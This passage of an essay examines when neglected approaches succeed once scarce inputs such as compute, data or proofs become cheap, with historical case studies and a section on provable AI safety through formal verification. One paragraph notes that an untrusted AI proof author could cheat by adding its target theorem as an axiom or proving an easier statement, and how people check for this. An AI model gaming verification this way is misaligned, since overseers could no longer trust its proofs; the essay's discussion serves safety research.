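Growth in training compute faces a different limit. Part of the fivefold yearly growth came from longer training runs. The computing power devoted to a leading run was growing only about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. When runs can't get any longer, developers can increase compute faster than the world's stock grows only by taking a larger share of it, which Epoch AI notes they can't do forever. Faster chip production would require a large increase in spending that is already near $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030. A neglected approach gets none of this spending, but if Wright's law holds, it still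 benefits because the spending funds the production that makes chips cheaper.

The supply of text written by people does not follow this kind of exponential trend. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion usable *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date could come sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheaper to run. With five times the usual amount, it would be 2027, according to a Silicon Canals article looking back at the forecast. To get around the shortage, developers can generate text by machine, use data from other fields or find methods that learn more from each example. Finding such methods depends on a new idea rather than an input,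 so a trend line can't predict when it will happen.

The fastest trend is in the output of AI models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, if an approach is held back by a shortage of work that language models can do, that work may become a million times cheaper in six to nine years. People with small budgets would benefit too, because the price itself is falling. But the trend has only a few years of data behind it, and rapid trends are the least predictable.

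### When waiting finishes a computation sooner

If computers keep getting cheaper, waiting to start a long calculation may let it finish sooner. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this is true in a half-serious paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed a fixed budget that buys one computer, and computing power per dollar that doubles every 18 months.

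Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. If the astronomers wait s months first, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the total time until they finish is

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the run by about 3.85 per cent, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 18. Waiting therefore pays as long as 3.85 per cent of the run is more than a month, and this is true of any run longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The best plan is to wait until the calculation would take 26 months and then start. Setting N × 2^(−s/18) equal to 26 and solving for s gives the best wait:

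s = 26 × ln(N/26)

| Run on today's computer | Best wait | Total time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 years | 4.8 years | 7.0 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |

For any other doubling time, the threshold is the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. Epoch AI now measures a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, which gives a threshold of about 29 months. For a program limited by memory bandwidth, the threshold is about 13 years, so almost any such calculation should start at once.

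*Simulations* (2012), a later guide to computer simulation, gives the same calculation but warns that Moore's law only extends a past trend and will eventually break down. Waiting can still save time if that happens early, though. Suppose somebody postpones a 20-year run and progress stops after two years. A computer bought then would be 2.5 times as fast and would finish about ten years after the original start date, half the time the run would have taken without waiting.

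The assumption that the buyer is stuck with one machine matters more. Someone who rents computers can start now, save the work and move it to faster chips as they appear. Starting early then wastes some money but never delays the result.

Early results also have value. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomer's 2001 thesis, cites the 26-month rule when describing a parallel computer its author helped build to study stars. Soon after the machine was finished, processor speeds had quadrupled, and 16 new processors could have done the same job. The thesis calls this rapid ageing "just the nature of computer technology", but the machine had made the research feasible.

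### Why research is different

The waiting calculation assumes that the program already exists. In research, people still have to work out what the program should be, and a faster computer shortens only part of that work.

In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec made a simple model of the choice between computers and people. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer of 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Moravec then imagined dismissing some of the researchers and sharing out their computing money among the rest:

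| Researchers | Computing power for each, relative to the first case | Year when the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Dismissing 99 per cent of the field brings the hardware forward by only six years. Moravec did not include spending the saved salaries on computers, but that would gain at most another year. Ten people would then have to make in 14 years all the discoveries that 1,000 people would have made in 20. Moravec thought such a small group could not do enough trial and error. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

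Hanson replied that the model also needed estimates of how many trials the problem takes, what each trial costs and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. One could then calculate the best plan. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and "hire millions of researchers the day the hardware is cheap enough".

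Hanson's condition is the weak point of that plan, as he presumably intended. A million people hired on the same day would have nobody to teach them. Many discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so extra people can't make them all at the same time. Researchers needed a way to train the hidden layers of neural networks before they could learn how to choose good starting weights, and they needed both before they could find out what happened in very large networks. Even experienced groups took about three years to make good use of the chips and pictures they had by 2009.

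Fully funding an approach from the start wastes money on experiments that will soon cost almost nothing. Karpathy's rerun of a three-day experiment from 1989 took 90 seconds. It makes sense to start early on work that needs little of the scarce input, such as developing theory, building tools and training people, and to put off large experiments until they are cheap.

Some early work will turn out to be useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for preventing severe harm from AI, warns that research on future problems may produce safeguards that prove infeasible or unnecessary. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe, and it recommends some investment in slower, riskier research, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check systems. How much wasted work is acceptable depends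 on how much harm a delay would do. More is acceptable in safety research than in computer chess, where delay does little harm, because a safety method that arrives late may be useless.

### What a funder can do

The cheapest policy is to keep a small group working. By Moravec's figures, ten researchers with ordinary computers cost $2 million a year, compared with $200 million for the whole field. Ten people have few chances of a lucky discovery, but they can keep the methods alive, train students and notice when the input becomes sufficient. Babbage had no such successors, and later engineers had to rediscover his ideas.

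A funder can also pay for a larger test every few years. Because small buyers pay a roughly constant price for compute, an experiment with ten times the usual budget shows what the approach will do on an ordinary budget in about six years, and one with a hundred times the budget shows what it will do in more than eleven. Each test also extends the scaling curve, which makes the next forecast more reliable. It helps to write down beforehand which results would justify more money or stopping, since the people running the test will usually want to continue. If a test would take longer than about 29 months on a computer bought today, the funder should wait to start it.

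The third possibility is to pay for the input itself, as Fei-Fei Li's team did when they built ImageNet. This wouldn't work for chips, because buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and another $10 million would hardly affect cumulative production. But if nobody else is making the input, the same sum can multiply the supply. If a field has 1,000 labelled examples, paying for 7,000 more gives it three doublings, and by Wright's law the later examples should cost less than the first. Before paying, the funder can ask the group to train on only part of the existing examples, to check that more would help.

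## Approaches that got the inputs: which succeeded and which failed

Neural networks succeeded once they had enough compute and labelled data, but people often tell that story partly because it ended well. Other approaches also received large amounts of a once-scarce input, and their results varied widely. Computer weather forecasting became a great success, but drug discovery became much less productive while its tools became vastly cheaper, and three ambitious computing projects of the 1980s achieved much less than their founders had hoped.

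### Weather prediction

In the 1910s, forecasters at Britain's Meteorological Office kept an index of old weather maps. They looked for one that resembled the current map and expected the weather to develop as it had then. Lewis Fry Richardson, who joined the Office in 1913, wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics instead. The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes had already listed seven equations for seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind. Richardson would record these quantities at points on a grid, work out by arithmetic how each would change over a short time, and repeat the calculation from the new values.

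Richardson published the method in 1922 with one example worked by hand. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, calls the result "something of a calamity". Richardson calculated that the air pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, in six hours, but the actual pressure had hardly changed.

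Richardson lacked computing power, but a fast computer would have given him the same wrong answer. Lynch rebuilt the calculation as a computer program, ran it on Richardson's data and got a pressure change of 145.4 hectopascals. When he smoothed the starting data with a mathematical filter, the change fell to less than one hectopascal. Winds and pressures nearly balance each other in the real atmosphere, but they were out of balance in Richardson's data, and this set off huge, fast-moving waves in the calculation that swamped the weather. Richardson traced the error to the starting winds and suggested smoothing them, so he came close to finding the missing idea.

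Richardson was short of other ideas too. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, points out that in 1904 the Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had shown that any attempt to predict pressure from the flow of air in and out of a region would fail. The pressure change depends on a small difference between large flows, and nobody could measure winds accurately enough to find it. In the 1920s, three mathematicians proved that such calculations go wrong if the time step is too long for the grid spacing. Roughly, the fastest wave must not cross more than one grid square per step. A wave moving at 300 metres per second crosses a 200-kilometre square in about 11 minutes, and Richardson had used a much longer step.

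In the 1940s the American meteorologist Jule Charney avoided these difficulties by simplifying the equations so they no longer produced the fast waves. By then, balloons carrying radio transmitters were also supplying regular measurements from the upper air, an input Richardson had lacked. In 1950 Charney's group made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the group could only just keep up with the weather, but the forecasts reproduced its large-scale features reasonably well.

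Charney simplified the equations partly to reduce the computation they required. His group had first planned to use equations closer to Richardson's, but these needed such short time steps that the calculation might have been too much for the computer the group expected to use. In 1966, when computers had become fast enough, the German and American weather services adopted the fuller equations, and the American forecasts improved at once. By 2006 the main European forecasting centre had about 10 billion times ENIAC's speed, and the useful range of forecasts had been growing by about a day per decade.

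All five conditions held by 1950, but Shortage did not hold in 1922, because ideas were missing as well as inputs. A reader of Richardson's book at the time would have been right to doubt that faster arithmetic was enough. Many readers went further and dropped the whole approach, discouraged by the amount of calculation and the one disastrous forecast.

### Drug discovery

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is about a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

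The inputs were meanwhile improving enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list some of the gains:

- During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold.
- DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.
- The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

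Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how research could get worse as its tools got better. A company can't try every compound on patients, so it relies on cheaper tests, such as checking whether a compound sticks to a certain protein or cures a mouse. Let Y be a compound's score on the test and R its true performance in patients, both in standard deviations from the average. Scannell and Bosley assume that Y and R follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, which they call the test's *predictive validity*. The test ranks compounds in exact order of their true performance if ρ is 1, and gives no information about that performance if ρ is 0.

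The company goes ahead with compounds that score at least y, and a compound succeeds if R is at least r. The share of chosen compounds that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Testing more compounds raises this share because the company can be more selective. If it tests 100 compounds for each one it wants, it can require a score in the top 1%, which means at least 2.32 standard deviations above average. If it tests 1,000, it can require 3.09. Testing ten times as many compounds therefore raises the required score by less than 0.8 standard deviations. The gain in patients is even smaller, because compounds that score Y on the test have an average true performance of only ρ × Y.

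Suppose that one compound in 100 would succeed in patients, and the company wants a compound that just passes the test to have roughly a 30 per cent chance of being one of them. The model then gives these figures:

| Correlation between test and patients | Score a compound needs | Compounds tested for each one that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 4.7 | 600,000 |
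| 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.5 billion |

A fall in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 cancels a tenfold increase in testing, and a further fall to 0.4 cancels another sixtyfold increase. Scannell and Bosley similarly conclude that a change of 0.1 can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. They suspect that most people in drug research would consider such a change small, or would never notice it among the experimental noise.

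Using several mediocre tests in a row doesn't help much. In another of their calculations, a tenth of all compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 tested. Finding one takes 33 compounds with two tests that have correlations of 0.7, and 70 with three tests that have correlations of 0.6. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts little about patients.

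The correlation can explain the long decline only if it fell over time. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, for example, led to drugs that worked. Once the patents ran out, these drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for more. Research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers often tried compounds directly on patients. They tested few compounds, sometimes in ways that would horrify people today, but the results predicted effects in patients very well.

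This is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody can calculate the correlation precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts more weight on the cheap older drugs that a new drug has to beat. These now make up more than 90 per cent of American prescriptions. Productivity might have fallen even further without cheap sequencing and screening.

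The modest recovery since about 2010 fits the model fairly well. Genetic methods have produced better tests for some rare diseases with simple causes. Companies have won more approvals for drugs to treat these diseases, though each new drug now suits fewer patients.

Supply held in drug discovery, but Aim did not. It became much cheaper to test whether a molecule sticks to a protein, but people wanted to know whether the molecule would make patients better. (A mathematical proof about an AI system has a comparable weakness if its specification leaves out what people care about.) If Scannell and Bosley are right that drug discovery mainly lacked good tests, Shortage failed too, because the number of compounds was never what limited progress.

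Something similar may be happening with AI. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports estimates that AI shortens the early stages of finding a drug by 30 to 70 per cent, while overall success rates in clinical trials remain about the same. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that the few AI-discovered drugs to reach trials have done better than others in the first phase, but the advantage might not last. The first phase mainly checks safety, so it isn't a strong test of whether a drug works. Scannell had expected AI to help only modestly in the near term, because for many untreated diseases it would have to learn from data produced by the same poor tests.

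### The Fifth Generation project

Researchers who lack computing power can try to build it themselves. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build fast parallel computers for *logic programming*, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, it can infer that Anna is Ben's parent from "Anna is Ben's mother" and "every mother is a parent". According to the project's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, this kind of inference from stored knowledge was to be the core of future computing.

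The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, an outside evaluator put the performance of its machines at about 100 million inferences per second and judged that this more than met the original target, although the inferences were perhaps not quite of the kind first meant. Another evaluator, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, praised the "enormous gains" from parallel computing and the use of logic as a single framework for both machines and software (Bibel 1992, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*).

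The project failed commercially. Its machines could draw conclusions from rules very quickly, but people still had to write the rules. If knowledge was the limiting input, Shortage did not hold. Advantage failed as well, because ordinary computers were improving rapidly and people could also use them for everything else. The two evaluations show that a team can fully meet its goal for an input without finding out whether that input was what the approach needed.

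### The Connection Machine

The inventor Danny Hillis founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 very simple processors. Many people told him it could never work because of Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, extra processors can never make the program more than 1/s times as fast. If s is 5 per cent, even 65,536 processors make the program less than 20 times as fast.

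In *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, a 2016 interview with Web of Stories, Hillis explains that the objection failed because the rule assumes people run the same problem on a bigger machine, when in practice they run bigger problems. If the sequential part stays the same size while the data grow, the sequential fraction s shrinks and more processors keep helping. A mathematical proof that an approach can't benefit from more of an input therefore applies only if people use the input the way the proof assumes.

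The machine still didn't help AI much. Hillis says people tried running neural networks on it, but it was "thousands of times too slow", and he was off by a factor of a thousand or perhaps a million. Closing that gap would take 10 to 20 doublings, or 15 to 30 years if each doubling takes 18 months. His customers used the machine to look for oil and design aeroplanes instead.

In 1992, Moravec got 40 MIPS from a Connection Machine, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation, and he concluded that two workstations would have been cheaper and more convenient. A later model had faster links between its processors, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford.

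Moravec also told Hanson that this was typical of special-purpose machines for AI, whose hardware and software always took about five years to get working well enough to use. By then, ordinary computers offered the same power for less. In five years, computing improves about tenfold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every year. A special-purpose machine therefore needs at least that large an advantage when its designers start work just to match ordinary computers when they finish. Graphics chips avoided this problem because video-game players paid for a new generation every year or two.

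The Connection Machine's designers had the right general idea about parallel computing, but the machine failed mainly because they could not deliver nearly enough of it. Their company went bankrupt in the 1990s.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense, the everyday knowledge that people seldom write down, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. His staff entered this knowledge by hand as statements in a formal language. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest from text.

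Some of the researchers Hanson describes thought AI was limited by a lack of knowledge, and Cyc was the most determined attempt to encode that knowledge. After several decades it held millions of statements. It had some commercial uses, but it never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had wanted.

Cyc's main input was skilled labour, which does not halve in price every two years, so Supply was weak from the start. The number of statements grew because people kept paying for more of them. Advantage also failed once language models began to learn everyday knowledge from ordinary text. AI could now write formal statements far more cheaply than Lenat's staff, but this may have come too late to help Cyc, because the same AI systems already have much of the knowledge. It is harder to say whether an idea was missing too, because Cyc would look much the same whether its collection was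 too small for it to learn by reading or no size would have been enough.

The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Input and how much it improved | Result | Conditions that held | Conditions that failed or are in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction | Compute, about 10 billion-fold from 1950 to 2006; regular upper-air measurements | Success | All five by 1950 | Shortage in 1922 |
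| Drug discovery | Molecules made per chemist, 800-fold; sequencing speed, over a billionfold | A hundredfold fall in new drugs per research dollar, 1950–2010 | Supply | Aim, Shortage; Response and Advantage unclear |
| Fifth Generation | Inference speed, to about 100 million a second | Met its speed target but failed commercially | Response, Supply | Shortage, Advantage; Aim unclear |
| Connection Machine | Parallel compute, but only twice a desktop's speed on Moravec's program | Useful in engineering, little used in AI | Response and Aim, for neural networks | Supply, Advantage |
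| Cyc | Hand-written knowledge, to millions of statements | Some commercial uses, no general common sense | Aim | Supply, Advantage; Response and Shortage unclear |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Another person could reasonably blame Cyc's failure on a missing idea, or attribute more of the fall in drug productivity to competition from older drugs.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware affects all of these computing cases. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The idea would have been prohibitively expensive for anyone without GPUs or a company's data centre.

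Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logic and hand-written rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these tools well.

She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle objects seen from different angles better than ordinary networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and similar chips, which are designed mainly to multiply matrices. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two or three years to develop, and is profitable only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already popular.

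*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, replies that researchers can also influence the hardware. It recommends writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which prepares the methods and gives manufacturers a reason to build the chips. This can be expensive when researchers also have to build the machine, as with the Fifth Generation and the Connection Machine, but writing only the software costs much less.

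Another reply is that the hardware lottery has benefits as well as risks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that hardware favouring one approach concentrates effort on something that works now, as happened when researchers began running neural networks on GPUs. It also warns that chips built for transformers could lock researchers into a design that is merely convenient.

Some people have hoped that reprogrammable chips would end the hardware lottery. In the 1998 exchange on Moravec's paper, the engineer Dan Clemmensen guessed that a good desktop computer with less than $6,000 worth of these chips added could match Deep Blue without being limited to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming." More than twenty years later, Hooker found that programming even simple methods on such chips was still painful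 and slow.

The lottery argument is harder to apply to a particular neglected approach. Supporters of almost any failed idea can say that the available hardware didn't suit it, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. But researchers can often test the claim in part. Capsule networks run on ordinary processors, so researchers can train small ones and see whether they make better use of each operation than ordinary networks trained on the same data. If they don't, a chip designed for capsules would have to run each operation much more efficiently to be worth building.

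### What a success rate would require

The success of neural networks is poor evidence of how often neglected approaches succeed once their inputs improve, because people chose the example after seeing the result. People also classify approaches by outcome. They say an approach had been missing an input if it succeeds once that input becomes cheap, but if it fails, they usually call it a dead end and stop asking what it lacked.

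Sutton, Moravec and Hooker all took their examples from approaches whose outcomes they already knew. None of them used a systematic sample of input-starved approaches, so nobody can work out a success rate from their essays. The cost records that Farmer and Lafond studied are more systematic, but they cover inputs rather than the approaches that use them. The five cases above include one success, but they can't provide a success rate either, because each was chosen to illustrate something.

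Studying only the successes can't show whether being short of an input is a sign of promise. Suppose a field tries 200 approaches and ten succeed, eight of which had once been short of an input. If 95 of the 190 failures had been short of one too, then 8 of the 103 input-starved approaches succeeded, or about 8 per cent, compared with 2 of the other 97, or about 2 per cent. Being short of an input is a useful sign in this case, although most approaches that had been short of one still failed. If 152 of the failures had been short of an input, the success rate would be 5 per cent in both groups and the sign would be worthless. In both cases, someone who studied only the successes would find that 80 per cent had been short of an input and might take this for a very strong sign.

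A proper study would need records of the losers, and it might go like this:

1. Take a complete list from one date, such as every AI proposal that a funding agency received in 1985, including those it rejected.
2. Ask judges who don't know the outcomes to mark which approaches were short of an input, and how much more they needed.
3. Find out whether that much of the input ever arrived. If it didn't, the case is evidence about Supply but not about the other conditions.
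4. Fix the definition of success and the deadline in advance. Counting from 1986, neural networks would fail a study with a 20-year deadline and pass one with a 30-year deadline.
5. Follow the approaches that were not short of an input in the same way, for comparison.

The sample would have to be large. If 5 approaches out of 50 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes about 200 approaches in each group. Few fields have tried that many separate approaches, so the study would probably have to combine several fields, and researchers would have to decide whether approaches as different as a weather model and a cancer drug can be counted together.

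## Provable safety: how fast the cost of proof is falling

Nobody has measured how often approaches that lack an input succeed, so each new case needs its own evidence on the five conditions. Provable safety is a good case to try because its scarce input, mathematical proof, has changed so recently. Experts used to take years to write the proofs it needs, but in 2026 AI systems wrote some very large ones in weeks. The clearest figures come from ordinary software, because people have been proving things about programs for decades.

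### What a proof about a program establishes

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. The precise statement of that requirement is the *specification*. A very small example is a function that removes the minus sign from a whole number:

```
abs(x):
    if x < 0, return -x
    otherwise, return x
```

Its specification could be: for every whole number x, the result is at least 0, and it equals either x or −x. The second half matters because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy the first half. The proof has two cases:

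- If x is less than 0, the function returns −x, which is greater than 0.
- Otherwise it returns x, which is at least 0.

Every whole number falls into one of the two cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs, while testing the function on a million numbers checks only those million.

The proof assumes that whole numbers can be as large as we like. Many programs store them in 32 bits, which can hold only numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and on most machines negating it returns the same number. Anyone trying to prove the specification for 32-bit numbers would get stuck on the first case and find the bug. A random test would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it.

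### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

A *proof checker* is a program, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that mechanically checks whether every step of a proof is valid. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences to search, but the checker only has to look at 20 steps.

The checker also applies the same rules to every author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Human reviewers are slower and less certain to catch errors. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles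 took a year to repair.

An untrusted author could still cheat without writing an invalid step, either by adding the theorem it was supposed to prove as an extra axiom or by proving an easier theorem instead. People can catch both tricks without reading the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes both checks on the Lean version of the proof that its AI model, Claude, wrote in late 2026. Anthropic's researchers confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

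People still have to trust the checker, but it is a small program that many projects use, so those projects can share the work of examining it carefully.

### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements people set. They call this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their plan doesn't depend on people understanding everything inside the AI. They reason that an AI can do harm only through its actions, so people can require a proof that an action is safe before allowing it. For example, an AI running a chemical plant might have to prove that opening a valve would keep the pressure below a limit, and the valve would stay shut if the proof failed the check.

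Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write all these proofs. They say the work can become increasingly routine "thanks to AI-powered advances in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability". (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute.) They were betting that proofs, the programme's scarce input, would soon become easy to produce.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

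- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the absolute-value example, the rules of arithmetic serve as the world model. Changing them from numbers of unlimited size to 32-bit numbers made the theorem false, even though the function and its specification stayed the same. Dalrymple and colleagues also look to AI for help in finding proofs. Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with the verifier, and somebody still has to get the world model and the specification right.

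### What proof cost before AI

The usual benchmark for how much work a large proof takes is seL4, a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C code and its proof as 200,000 lines. The proof is therefore 23 times as long as the code. It took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for about every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years.

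The figure of 20 person-years somewhat overstates the labor such a proof needs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who did the proof, wrote in *seL4* (2009) that about nine of those years went into general tools and libraries. They estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take them about six. That would still be far too much work for most software.

Other large proofs from the same period have similar proportions. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, at eight times the length of the compiler. In mathematics, Georges Gonthier's machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

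Computers had already found a few proofs without people's help. In 1996 the program EQP proved Herbert Robbins's conjecture that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". By Moravec's figures, this took five weeks at 50 MIPS, or about 150 trillion instructions. A computer a thousand times as fast would need less than an hour.

Even on a much faster computer, EQP would not have got much further on harder problems. With ten plausible moves at each step, a thousandfold increase in speed lets an exhaustive search look only three steps deeper. EQP searched more selectively than that, but a proof the size of seL4's was still far beyond it. Writing such proofs by computer required a good way of guessing which steps are worth trying, which language models eventually provided.

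### Finding proofs

AI theorem proving covers several jobs, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others. One is finding a proof for a theorem that a person has already written in a form the checker accepts.

Until recently, competition problems were the standard test of this. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later, a system from the company Harmonic wrote Lean proofs for five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score.

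AI then began to help with research problems. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* lists three open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI-assisted systems helped to solve within a year. Anthropic also mentions that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced new mathematics. AI is therefore well past the point where its difficulties in finding proofs seem to come from a missing idea.

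### Translating mathematics into formal language

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was a different job, because Wiles's proof already existed. Claude had to rewrite it in steps small enough for Lean to check. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long, but it relies on centuries of earlier results, only a small part of which had been formalised. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project to do the work in 2024, and people expected it to take years. The plan for its first phase alone is 86 pages long.

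Claude finished in 11 days. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of the model together wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions about which parts to do first.

More of the input was not enough by itself. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and a plain-language description of every theorem let them find and reuse one another's results. Excluding boilerplate, the failed attempts supplied only about 7 per cent of the lines in the finished proof.

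Translating a proof is safer than translating a statement, because the checker rejects a proof if the AI makes a mistake translating it, but may accept a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI translator that received the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

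Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted the form of 89.5 per cent of its translations, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original, so roughly a third of the statements Lean accepted meant something else. The Fermat project avoided this problem because people had already put the right statement in Mathlib and it is only one line long, but a large program has no such ready-made statement.

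### Proving things about software

Writing a new program together with its proof is easier than proving something about an existing one, because the author can choose code that suits the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, which passes much of the proving to an automatic solver. They succeeded on 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to spell out more of the proof. *Who watches the watchers* describes a larger, later success, in which ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program.

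Most software that people depend on already exists, and nobody designed it to be formally verified. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported the biggest result so far on such code. Anthropic and a company called Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. The method turned those tests into theorems:

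1. Take an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes whatever input it receives to one part of a library.
2. Compile the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple set of instructions.
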